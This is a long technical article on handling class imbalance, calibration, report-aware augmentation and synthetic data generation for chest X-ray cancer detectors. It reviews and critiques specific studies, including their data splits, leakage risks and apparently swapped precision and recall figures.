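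A team with too few cancer scans might instead add some from another hospital. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-Ray Image-Based Diagnostics*, show why this is risky. They trained 11 networks to detect pneumonia on scans from two archives. Every training set was half pneumonia, but the share of the pneumonia scans that came from the first archive varied from 0% to 100%. When all the pneumonia scans came from one archive and all the other scans from the other, the network was almost always right on test scans divided the same way and almost always wrong when the archives were swapped. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from text printed on the images. Networks relied on that text to some extent even at a 60:40 split. The two classes therefore need to be in the same proportion within each hospital's scans, not only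 in the dataset as a whole.

### Weighting the scans instead

Weighted sampling changes how often training draws each scan, without changing the dataset. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the common version, in which a scan's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its class. In our example, each cancer is 99 times as likely to be drawn as each healthy scan. Half the draws are then cancers, so each cancer appears about 50 times per pass and the network may memorise it, as with oversampling. Only about 40% of the healthy scans appear in any one pass, but the selection differs each time, and 20 passes cover virtually all of them.

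A class-weighted loss draws scans in the ordinary way but counts errors on the rare class more heavily. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, gives the usual formulas. The weight for class *c* is

w_c = N / (C × n_c)

where N is the number of training scans, C the number of classes and n_c the number of scans in class *c*. The loss for a batch of B scans is then

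L = −(1/B) Σ w_y ln p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to a scan's correct class, and w_y is the weight of that class. For our hospital, the weight is 10,000 / (2 × 100) = 50 for a cancer and 10,000 / (2 × 9,900) = 0.505 for a healthy scan. Most batches still contain no cancer, and the occasional batch that has one produces a sudden large adjustment. Mislabelled scans in the rare class also count 50 times over. That matters when software has read the labels from reports, as in MIMIC-CXR.

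| Method | Cancers in one pass | Healthy scans in one pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100, once each | 9,900, once each | Most batches have no cancer |
| Random undersampling | 100, once each | 100, once each | Loses 9,800 healthy scans |
| Random oversampling | 100, 99 times each | 9,900, once each | Memorised cancers, slow training |
| Weighted sampling | 100, about 50 times each | About 3,900 different scans in 5,000 draws | Memorised cancers |
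| Class-weighted loss | 100, once each, with weight 50 | 9,900, once each, with weight 0.505 | Uneven adjustments, amplified label errors |

Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues devised for finding objects in photographs, reduces the weight of scans that the network already classifies well, whichever class they belong to:

FL = −α(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y

Here α is an optional class weight, and γ controls how strongly the loss reduces the weight of easy scans. With γ = 2 and no α, if the network gives a healthy scan a 99% probability of being healthy, focal loss multiplies the scan's ordinary loss of 0.01 by 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. If the network gives a cancer only a 10% probability of being cancer, the scan keeps 81% of its loss. This stops thousands of easy healthy scans from outweighing the few difficult cancers. But a mislabelled scan looks like a difficult one, so it keeps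 nearly all of its weight. Focal loss also distorts the scores, because the output that minimises it is generally not the true probability.

### Split by patient, then balance

All of these methods belong inside the training data. A sound order of work is:

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups, so that all of a patient's scans stay together.
2. Leave the validation and test groups at the ratio the hospital sees.
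3. Balance the training group, and calculate any class weights from that group alone.
4. Choose the threshold and check calibration on the validation group.
5. Run the finished detector on the test group.

Suppose our hospital sets aside a fifth of its 10,000 patients for testing. If it splits the data before undersampling, the test group has 20 patients with cancer and 1,980 without. If it first undersamples to 200 patients, a fifth of those is 20 with cancer and 20 without. This test set is as artificially balanced as the training set, so precision and F1 describe a hospital where half the patients have cancer. Specificity is calculated from only 20 patients, so one extra false alarm lowers it by five percentage points.

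The Edinburgh team balanced its data before splitting it in both studies. In the follow-up, it applied One-Sided Selection to the whole collection, then used 80% of the remaining scans for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The selection removes healthy scans that closely resemble diseased ones, which makes the test easier, but it also removes redundant healthy scans, many of which are easy to classify. The net effect could be to raise or lower specificity.

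Oversampling before the split is worse, because it puts copies of the same cancer X-ray in both the training and test sets. With 99 copies of each cancer X-ray and four-fifths of the data in training, almost every cancer X-ray in the test set would have a duplicate in the training set. SMOTE causes a subtler version of the problem when it builds a training example partly from a test patient's data.

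These mistakes are common. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 studies that applied resampling, mostly to tables of data. In 46, the researchers resampled before splitting the data, and in 46 they tested on resampled data. The review also describes more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

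### Does balancing improve the ranking?

Kotevska, Goethert and colleagues (*Extending the Horizon of Early Diagnosis*, 2026) tested different class ratios on chest X-rays. They used routine scans from the Veterans Affairs health service in Boston and identified later lung-cancer diagnoses from its cancer registry. Their first-year dataset has 169,001 images from 28,637 patients. Of these images, 1,065 (about one in 159) were followed by a diagnosis within a year. A second dataset counts diagnoses within two years and has 1,560 positive images.

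The team split the data by patient and used the same test set throughout. They compared two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. One was first trained on everyday photographs, and the other had additional training on X-rays of pneumonia and COVID-19. The table gives their AUCs as percentages.

| Cancer to non-cancer ratio in training | Photographs, one year | Pneumonia X-rays, one year | Photographs, two years | Pneumonia X-rays, two years |
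|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Undersampled to 1:1 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 57.2 |
| Undersampled to 1:2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Undersampled to 1:3 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 55.8 |

The 1:1 ratio did best in three of the four columns, but in most cases 1:2 and 1:3 did worse than the original ratio. If balance itself helped, they should have fallen between the original ratio and 1:1. Lost data can't explain why they did worse than 1:1, since the 1:3 training set has three times as many healthy scans as the 1:1 set. Oversampling gave AUCs from 50.5 to 61.6, also with no clear trend.

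The 1:1 ratio may have had an advantage because the team corrected for imbalance twice at the other ratios. The paper describes both weighted sampling and a class-weighted loss for these two networks. If the team used both in every run, the "original" ratio was not an uncorrected baseline, and the cancers received extra weight twice at every ratio except 1:1, where the class weights are equal and neither correction has any effect.

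The 4.8-point gain could also be due to chance. The team ran each setting only three times, and the standard deviations for the first-year photograph network were 0.9 points at the original ratio and 1.7 at 1:1. The gain is larger than this variation between runs, but the standard deviations don't account for chance in which patients ended up in the test set, and this was the largest gain among 24 comparisons with the original ratio. The result also depends on the choice of score. On balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the same network scored almost the same at 1:1 (64.7%) and 1:3 (64.4%).

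Kotevska and colleagues do not give the share of cancers in their test set, but it can be calculated from their scores. One two-year run had a sensitivity of about 0.81, a balanced accuracy of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.69, which imply a specificity of 2 × 0.63 − 0.81 = 0.45 and a precision of about 0.60. Those values are consistent only if roughly half the test images were cancers. At the dataset's own ratio of cancers to non-cancers, the precision would be 1.4% and the F1 about 0.03. The AUCs don't depend on this ratio, so the comparison in the table still holds, but the F1 scores are a very poor guide to performance in a hospital.

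The task was also harder than detection, because a positive label means that a diagnosis followed within one or two years, and some of those tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray or may not have existed yet. The team shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves a one-centimetre nodule about six pixels wide. The authors acknowledge that their AUC of 64 is weak. A class ratio that helps with such a faint signal may make no difference to a network trained to detect visible masses.

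Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, ran a cleaner comparison, though on X-rays of arms and hands. Their training set had 19,741 normal scans and 3,948 abnormal ones. They trained two kinds of network five times with each method.

| Method | AUC, DenseNet | AUC, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched data | 0.866 | 0.859 |
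| Random undersampling | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| Random oversampling | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| Class-weighted loss | 0.862 | 0.860 |

Undersampling lowered the AUC by one to two points, and the other two methods made almost no difference. The paper recommends oversampling and reweighting for powerful models, but bases that advice mainly on its results for text and tables. It also reports a test set with five normal scans for every abnormal one, yet the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are compatible only with a test set that was about 48% abnormal.

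A 5:1 ratio is mild, and datasets where cancer appears in 1 in 100 scans or fewer may need stronger correction. Still, undersampling hurt performance here even though it kept a third of the data, and 1:1 undersampling at 1% prevalence would keep only a fiftieth. On this evidence, a chest X-ray team should keep its healthy scans and compare weighted sampling or a class-weighted loss with an uncorrected baseline. The team could also train the whole network on the natural ratio and then retrain only its final classifying step on balanced data, as Intharah and colleagues describe. In the research on photographs that they cite, this worked better than balancing the data from the start.

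### Turning a balanced score back into a risk

A network trained on equal numbers of cancer and healthy scans estimates risk as if half of all patients had cancer, so its probabilities are far too high for a clinic, where cancer is much rarer. If the scans were chosen at random within each group, a short formula corrects the probabilities.

The formula uses odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of cancer for a patient with image *x* are

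odds after seeing *x* = [P(*x* | cancer) / P(*x* | no cancer)] × odds before seeing *x*

The term in square brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the image is of people with cancer than of people without. Random undersampling changes how many patients there are in each class but not what their scans look like, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Therefore

model odds = likelihood ratio × training odds of cancer

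true odds = likelihood ratio × clinic odds of cancer

Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

**true odds = model odds × (clinic odds of cancer ÷ training odds of cancer)**

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of X-rays with and without cancer gives an X-ray a score of 0.90, and 1.4% of the clinic's patients have cancer. The model odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, the training odds are 1, and the clinic odds are 0.014 / 0.986 = 0.0142. The true odds are therefore 9 × 0.0142 = 0.128, a probability of 0.128 / 1.128, or about 11%. A score of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 1.4%, the same as before the X-ray. A score of 0.986 would correspond to an even chance of cancer.

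The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same, and a threshold of 0.90 on the uncorrected scores flags the same patients as a threshold of 11% on the corrected ones. The correction matters when a doctor reads the score as a risk, or when a hospital sets its threshold at the risk that justifies a CT. The same formula works for weighted sampling and for a class-weighted loss, using the ratio of cancer to non-cancer cases after weighting as the training odds.

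The formula assumes that the network's probabilities were accurate for the balanced data and that each class looks the same in training as in the clinic. One-Sided Selection violates the second assumption because it chooses healthy scans by their appearance, and SMOTE violates it because it creates synthetic cancer examples. Using only "No Finding" scans as the healthy class also violates it, because this leaves out other diseases. A network trained on the "Lung Lesion" label estimates the probability of a reported lesion, so the correction needs the odds of a lesion in the clinic, and the corrected probability is still that of a reported lesion rather than cancer.

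### What studies of calibration found

Much of the current concern goes back to van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They studied logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, using simulated data and a case study on ovarian cancer. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made the models greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome, and none raised the AUC. Resampling improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but moving the threshold improved it just as much.

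In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) checked whether this holds for real patients and more complex models. They used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, in which the outcome occurred in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions balanced 1:1 by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, then tested it at the original ratio. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (0 or 1), typically worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in ranking came from undersampling a very large dataset on low blood sugar in intensive care, which raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

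Andersen and colleagues also report a calibration intercept, which is roughly how far a model's log-odds are from the right level. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. By the odds formula, the intercept after 1:1 balancing should equal the logarithm of the clinic odds. The table compares that prediction with their results for three of the models.

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
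|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted decision trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

The match is close for undersampling and oversampling. The shift that the formula removes accounts for most of the damage in these three cases, although the fit is poorer for some of the other models. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested this kind of correction on simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial. The correction generally improved calibration, which was very poor without it. The formula can overcorrect badly for SMOTE, as the last row suggests.

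Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, takes a milder view of SMOTE. Liu tested two kinds of decision-tree model on five public datasets and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies with predictions sorted into ten bins. The error was 0.052 on untouched data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE also raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, so Liu considers it usually worth the increase in calibration error.

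The type of model explains much of this disagreement. In Andersen and colleagues' results for undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE raised the Brier score of the boosted trees from 0.027 to 0.043, while undersampling raised it to 0.184. That agrees with Liu, who tested only trees. But for coronary disease, SMOTE raised the score from 0.089 to 0.198 for logistic regression and from 0.098 to 0.160 for the neural network. Four of Liu's five datasets also had fewer than four common cases for each rare one, so SMOTE had little imbalance to correct. Liu's finding probably doesn't extend to a chest X-ray detector, which is a neural network and works with a ratio of 100 to 1 or worse.

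In Liu's most alarming result, undersampling a dataset with a 70:1 class ratio raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also half positive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of changing the ratio.

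The studies also differ on whether recalibration repairs the harm. Recalibration fits a new conversion from scores to probabilities on data that the model has not seen. Platt scaling shifts and stretches the log-odds, while isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Liu found that the error of the SMOTE models fell from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and to 0.025 with isotonic regression. The models trained on untouched data had an error of 0.052, but Liu did not recalibrate them, and they might have improved as well. The odds formula failed on SMOTE models, with an error of 0.090 before correction and 0.096 after. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo the damage. Andersen and colleagues did not test recalibration thoroughly, and they advise training on the original data where possible.

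Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method for neural networks, is a poor choice here if used alone. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. In a two-class detector, a score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the number, although after 1:1 training it should become 1.4%. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) combines temperature scaling with weighted sampling to classify images of cervical cells into several types.

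Nearly all this evidence comes from tabular patient data, and Chen, Su and colleagues did not measure calibration in their X-ray experiment. The shift in probabilities should carry over to images, because the derivation of the odds formula doesn't depend on what *x* is. The finding that balancing rarely improves the AUC is less certain to carry over. A model for tabular data starts with meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure, whereas an image network has to learn useful features from the scans, and the mix of scans might affect which features it learns. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data for a similar reason.

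The shortage of cancer cases makes recalibration difficult for a chest X-ray team. A validation group of 1,000 patients at 1% prevalence has about ten cancers, which is far too few for isotonic regression and barely enough for Platt scaling, which estimates two parameters. The odds formula requires only the clinic's prevalence, so it is a sensible first step after random undersampling or weighting, with a check against observed cancers once enough patients have been followed up.

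## Augmenting scans that come with written reports

Most balancing methods change how much each cancer scan counts in training but add no new images. Augmentation makes altered copies of training scans, such as slightly rotated ones, that should keep the same labels. Rafferty and colleagues considered augmenting their 1,187 lesion scans but discarded healthy scans instead. They wrote that the images would be easy to augment, but that producing new reports "while maintaining the link between the report and the image is infeasible".

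The detector needs the reports because they provide the training labels for concepts such as "mass" or "nodule". The concept network could not learn from an altered X-ray without a report, and it would learn from incorrect labels if the report no longer matched the image.

### One report, five changes

If a report reads "2 cm nodule, left lower lobe, unchanged since the last film", some changes to the X-ray leave the whole report true, and others make part of it false.

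| Change to the X-ray | "2 cm nodule" | "Left lower lobe" | "Unchanged since the last film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | True | False | False, unless the last film is flipped too |
| Crop to 80% of the width, then enlarge | Nodule looks 2.5 cm wide, or is missing | True if the nodule is still in the frame | False |
| Rotate by 5 degrees | True | True | True |
| Brighten slightly | True | True | True |
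| Blend equally with a healthy scan | Nodule at half its contrast | Doubtful, with two sets of lungs | False |

A mirrored scan contradicts any report that names a side, unless the software also swaps "left" and "right" in the text. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023), a survey of systems that learn from images and text, warns about mirror flips for this reason. Even with the words swapped, the heart would point to the wrong side, which is very rare in real patients. Developers still use flips in training. *Self-Supervised Anatomical Consistency Learning for Vision-Grounded Medical Report Generation* (2025), for example, describes report-writing software whose training randomly mirrors scans from MIMIC-CXR.

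Rotations and brightness changes are safe only when they are small. Rotating the image by 90 degrees puts the lower lobe at the side, and even a 20-degree rotation would tilt the horizontal boundary that can form between air and fluid in a standing patient's chest. A large change in brightness can hide a faint nodule or make a soft one look calcified.

Blending a diseased patient's scan with a healthy patient's causes the most problems. If the healthy patient's report reads "lungs clear", neither report describes the blended image, and joining the two reports produces a contradiction. *MedCutMix* (2025) proposes a more careful mixing method that focuses on the disease and alters the images and reports together.

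Some reports don't match their image even before augmentation. One MIMIC-CXR report often covers two views, so the report paired with a front view may describe a nodule that shows only from the side. Every altered copy of that front view would repeat the mismatch. *CXR-CLIP* (2023), a system that learns to match X-rays with text, takes 256 image–text pairs from every 128 studies, which makes more use of each examination but doesn't remove this problem.

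Reports that compare a scan with earlier films also cause difficulty, because a single X-ray doesn't show whether a nodule has changed. A network can't reliably predict the label "unchanged" from one image. In later work, the Edinburgh team included "no interval change" among its phrases for a healthy scan. A report with that phrase and no mention of disease could therefore be labelled healthy even if the earlier film showed a mass.

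Negations also need care, because reports list absent findings as well as present ones. The team's software removes sentences that begin with phrases such as "no evidence of", and drops the rest of a sentence after words such as "without". It also removes sentences with misleading terms, such as "nodular opacity is likely a nipple shadow". If an editing program then adds fluid to the image, "no effusion" becomes false, but the software won't detect the conflict because it has already deleted that sentence.

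### Reusing the original report

"Infeasible" is too strong for this detector. It uses a report only to record whether each of the team's 28 phrases is present, so the sample report becomes "nodule: yes", with "no" for everything else. None of the phrases names a side, a size or a change over time, so even a mirrored scan could keep its original values. A few phrases refer to a position, such as "apical opacity" (a pale area at the top of the lung), but they remain true after a five-degree rotation. The team could have attached the original report to every slightly rotated or brightened copy.

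With nine altered copies of each lesion scan, the team would have had 11,870 lesion images and could have used 11,870 healthy scans instead of 1,187. Much of the benefit would probably have come from the extra healthy scans, which the team could have kept without altered copies by using oversampling or a class-weighted loss. The copies would also have taught the network to recognise tilted or darker nodules and made it harder for the network to memorise exact images.

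Augmented copies could not have supplied new tumours. However many the team made, it would still have had only 1,187 original lesion scans, some perhaps from the same patients. The claim that augmentation was infeasible is more reasonable if it refers to creating new tumours with matching reports, or if the model learns from the full wording of a report.

### Rewording the report

Changing the text is easier than changing the image. *CA-GCL* (2026), a method for CT scans, shuffles the sentences in each report and drops some at random, on the grounds that the order of the findings rarely matters and radiologists often leave out normal organs anyway. But shuffling can change what "It is unchanged" refers to, and random dropping can remove the only mention of a nodule. If every non-empty selection of sentences is equally likely, a five-sentence report loses any given sentence 15 times in 31,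 or about 48% of the time.

A language model can reword a whole report fluently, but it may drop a "no" or add a detail the radiologist never mentioned. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, used a language model to write descriptions for public scans that came only with labels and basic patient details. They acknowledge that some descriptions may contain hallucinations, and they trained their system further on real MIMIC-CXR reports.

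Rewording the reports would give the Edinburgh detector nothing new to learn from, because a correct paraphrase produces the same yes/no values as the original. A paraphrase that replaced "nodule" with a word outside the team's list would lose the concept.

### Generating X-rays to match the text

New tumours require new images, and most recent work produces them with diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise ε to a real X-ray. A network then predicts that noise from the noisy image *x*ₜ, the amount of noise *t* and the text *c*, and training minimises the squared error

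‖ε − ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To create an X-ray, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image emerges.

*TRCGL-Net* (2026) uses this method for findings with fewer than 500 training images in PadChest, a Spanish archive. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the disease text and once without it. The usual way to combine the two predictions is

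prediction without text + ω × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

A larger ω makes the images follow the text more closely but also tends to make them more alike, which is a drawback when the aim is to train a detector on more varied tumours.

About a year after the infeasibility claim, the Edinburgh team built *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), which creates both the report and the image. It starts with a real report and its yes/no values for 17 concepts, then changes some of those values, deletes sentences that mention the removed concepts and inserts a sentence from another report for each new one. A diffusion model then generates a matching X-ray. An inserted sentence could mention a side, size or comparison that makes no sense for the new patient. The team designed CoRPA to test classifiers against plausible diagnostic mistakes, and its images were poor training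 material.

That result comes from *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), which introduces CARPA, a successor to CoRPA. CARPA adds or removes findings in a real scan and leaves most of the anatomy unchanged, whereas CoRPA generates a whole new chest image, often with implausible ribs or a distorted heart. CARPA's instructions list only the findings that should be present, so the editor needs no instruction to "remove" a finding.

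The team trained seven networks on real scans to recognise five conditions, including suspected cancer, and then trained the final step of each network further on 10,000 synthetic images. With CoRPA images, F1 fell by 0.077 to 0.155. With CARPA images, it rose by 0.002 to 0.102, but the AUC fell slightly in six of the seven networks. The paper doesn't compare these results with further training on real scans, which might have raised F1 as much, and it gives no separate result for cancer. It is also unclear whether the team used CARPA to edit some test scans as well as training scans, in which case leakage could have inflated the gains.

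Two radiologists examined 100 CARPA images. They judged 94% and 88% to be real X-rays, but fully agreed with the intended findings in only 61% and 59%, and disagreed outright in 17% and 20%. A realistic image can therefore still have the wrong label. If the disagreement rates were the same for cancer, a radiologist would dispute roughly 200 to 240 of 1,187 synthetic cancers. Some of those disputes would reflect ordinary differences of opinion, but we can't tell how many because the study included no real scans for comparison.

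### Gains for lung lesions

Three studies measured what synthetic images add to the detection of lesions or nodules.

Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared 11 image generators in *CheXGenBench*. They trained a classifier on 20,000 real MIMIC-CXR scans, then added 20,000 synthetic ones from each generator in turn. Ji and colleagues tested their own generator in two experiments. In one, they added twice as many synthetic scans as real ones. In the other, they trained a network on synthetic scans, then on only 1% of the real ones.

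*A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (Goyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to paint synthetic nodules into real X-rays. Most of the team work for the software company Qure.ai. The user draws the nodule's outline and can choose features such as calcification or an irregular border. This makes a matching report much easier to write, because its position and size are known in advance. The team added 10,000 synthetic nodules to about 10,000 real ones and 100,000 normal scans.

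| Experiment | AUC without synthetic scans | AUC with synthetic scans | Real scans used to train the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutt and colleagues, lung lesions | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 237,388 for most generators |
| Ji and colleagues, all the real data | 0.674 | 0.708 | About 960,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, 1% of the real data | 0.517 | 0.655 | About 960,000 |
| Goyal and colleagues, company test set | 0.971 | 0.980 | 1.1 million, 28,000 with nodules |
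| Goyal and colleagues, JSRT | 0.856 | 0.902 | 1.1 million, 28,000 with nodules |

All the AUCs rose, but the last column makes the gains harder to interpret. Goyal and colleagues' generator learned from 28,000 real nodule scans that the detector never saw. Adding those scans directly to the detector's training set might have helped it more, but the team didn't test this. Also, JSRT has only 247 scans, so the AUC measured on it has a standard error of about 0.02.

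The "1%" in Ji and colleagues' experiment is similarly misleading. Their generator had trained on MIMIC-CXR and seven other archives, and they produced the synthetic scans from MIMIC-CXR reports, using the reports' labels. The network trained on few real scans but benefited indirectly from hundreds of thousands. A hospital with only 1% of the data could not train such a generator, though it could use someone else's.

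In Dutt and colleagues' results, some of the least realistic generators helped as much as the best ones. An early version of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, raised the lesion AUC to 0.73, while the generator with the most realistic images raised it to 0.70. If the gain came from new and accurate tumours, the more realistic generator should have raised the AUC more. Doubling the training set while keeping the number of passes the same also doubles the amount of training, and ordinary rotated copies might have had a similar effect. Realism mattered more for software that writes reports. Scans from the same early version of Stable Diffusion lowered most of the software's scores, while scans from the best generators raised them.

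*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether a generator can improve a classifier without more real scans. The researchers trained both the generator and the classifier on the same set of about 67,000 MIMIC-CXR scans, then generated 565,154 synthetic ones. Training the classifier on a mix of real and synthetic scans gave an average AUC across conditions of 0.770, compared with 0.772 for real scans alone. Training on the synthetic scans first and the real ones afterwards raised it to 0.798. On scans from the NIH archive, the same approach raised the average AUC from 0.661 to 0.726.

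So the order of training can matter more than the number of synthetic scans. This study did not address class imbalance, because the team kept each disease about as common in the synthetic data as in the real data. The automatic filter checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race, but not whether it showed the right disease. Existing classifiers recognised the requested diseases less well in the synthetic scans (average AUC 0.81) than in real ones (0.88).

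Generators tend to be worst at the findings that most need extra examples. Dutt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.947 between how common a finding is in the training data and how realistic the generated images of it are. Their best generator had a distance score of 45 for healthy scans and 163 for lung lesions, where lower means closer to real images. Calculating this score from fewer images tends to raise it, so the true relationship may be weaker.

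Augmentation can start with very few scans. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapted an existing generator to a rare chest X-ray finding using about 50 real images. Adding a moderate number of synthetic scans improved F1, but the benefit diminished as the number grew. *X-ray Insights Unleashed* (2025) takes scans that show both common and rare lesions and paints normal lung over the common ones. The rare lesions in the new images are therefore real rather than generated, but the archive already contained them.

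On this evidence, synthetic scans can improve lesion detection somewhat, especially if the generator was trained on scans that the detector's developers don't have. Nobody has shown that a generator trained on 1,187 lesion scans would add much to what those scans already provide. A team with that many lesion scans would do better to start by adding real scans from another archive with reports, such as CheXpert Plus, as long as it takes both cancer and healthy scans from there.

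### Copies of real patients

A generator may also reproduce a training scan almost exactly. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites Dar and colleagues, who detected such memorisation in about 37% of patient scans across CT, MRI and X-ray generators. A copied scan adds no new example of a tumour and may reveal a patient's identity.

Dutt and colleagues generated ten images from each of 2,000 training reports and used a network to estimate whether any of them showed the same patient as the original scan. Depending on the generator, 10% to 25% of the reports produced at least one image scoring above 0.85, their threshold for high risk. Scores were higher for scans with disease than for healthy ones, which is a concern for anyone generating images of cancers. Average scores for several generators came close to the 0.59 for pairs of real scans from one patient.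 That comparison probably exaggerates the risk, because each generated score was the highest of ten attempts.

*The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) found that marks left by removing personal details from MIMIC-CXR reports make memorisation more likely. Deleting those marks before training is a simple precaution.

Memorisation can also cause leakage. Suppose a team downloads a generator trained on all of MIMIC-CXR, then makes its own split of the archive. The generator's training data include the test patients' scans, so it may put near-copies of their tumours into the training set. Splitting the real scans by patient doesn't prevent this unless the generator's training data follow the same split.

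### Checking that a pair still agrees

The checks below are based on methods from these studies and on the problems in the sample report. Slightly rotated or brightened copies need only the first three checks.

1. Split the patients before creating anything, and use a generator that has never seen the test patients.
2. Break each report into separate statements about the finding, side, size, position, change over time and absence of disease. Remove comparisons with earlier films, and findings that are visible only in a view that isn't part of the pair.
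3. Write a rule for each image change. After a flip, swap "left" and "right" or remove the side. After a crop, keep the pair only if the whole lesion is still in the frame, and correct or remove its size. For a detector that uses only yes/no concepts, apply the rules to those concepts instead.
4. If the wording has changed, extract the concepts again and compare them with the intended list. Have a person read any report in which a negation has appeared or disappeared.
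5. If the image is synthetic or edited, have separate software write a report on it, then compare the concepts in that report with the intended ones. Rafferty and colleagues did this for CARPA. On average, about 49% of the concepts their software found were not intended, and it missed about 29% of those that were. Run the same test on real pairs first, because some of these errors come from the report-writing software.
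6. Ask a radiologist to review a random sample mixed with real pairs, without knowing which are which. If 100 synthetic pairs contain no mismatches, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
7. Find the most similar real scan for each synthetic one, and reject near-copies. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) uses two measures for this. Correlation between pixels finds copies with the same layout, while a network trained to detect copies also finds those that have been shifted or turned.

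## What a balanced test result means at real cancer rates

Rafferty and colleagues in Edinburgh tested their detector on 238 scans from their balanced collection. They report an F1 of 0.94 for their best version, against 0.78 for the InceptionV3 baseline, a standard image network that labels an X-ray "cancer" or "healthy" without using concepts.

The best version uses six concepts. The team first tried all 28 of the radiologist's phrases, but many were near-duplicates, such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The network's top-scoring phrase captured only 27% of the phrases in the reports, and the best F1 was 0.76. A radiologist then merged the phrases into mass, nodule, unremarkable and three kinds of irregularity, and the top concept captured 97%. That figure seems to cover all 2,374 scans, most of which the network had trained on. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no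 tests to the concept scores, gave the highest F1 for the second step, from concepts to diagnosis.

### Recovering the counts

A hospital can't tell from an F1 of 0.94 how many cancers the detector missed or how many healthy people it flagged. The paper gives precision and recall for seven models but no confusion matrices. Readers can still work out the counts, although the team appears to have swapped the labels "precision" and "recall".

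The published precision and recall values may have been swapped. An even split of 238 scans contains 119 cancers, and every published "precision" is a whole number divided by 119, to within rounding. The tree's 0.9495 is 113/119, for example, and the baseline's 0.8487 is 101/119. The denominator of precision is the number of scans a model flags, so if the names were right, all seven models would have flagged exactly 119 scans. The denominator of recall is the number of cancers, which is the same for every model tested on the same scans, yet the published "recall" values fit denominators from 74 to 140. If the names are swapped, both patterns make sense, because 119 is the number of cancers and the varying denominator is the number of scans each model flagged.

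The paper's wording also suggests that the team swapped precision and recall. The team prefers precision because it is "more interested in our model's ability to identify the positive class", but recall measures that ability. Passing the predictions and true labels to a scoring function in the wrong order would cause this error. F1 would stay the same because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which treats them alike.

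On this reading, the tree flagged 113 of the 119 cancers, for a sensitivity of 95.0%, and wrongly flagged eight of the 119 healthy scans, for a specificity of 93.3%. The baseline flagged 101 cancers and 39 healthy scans, for a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 67.2%.

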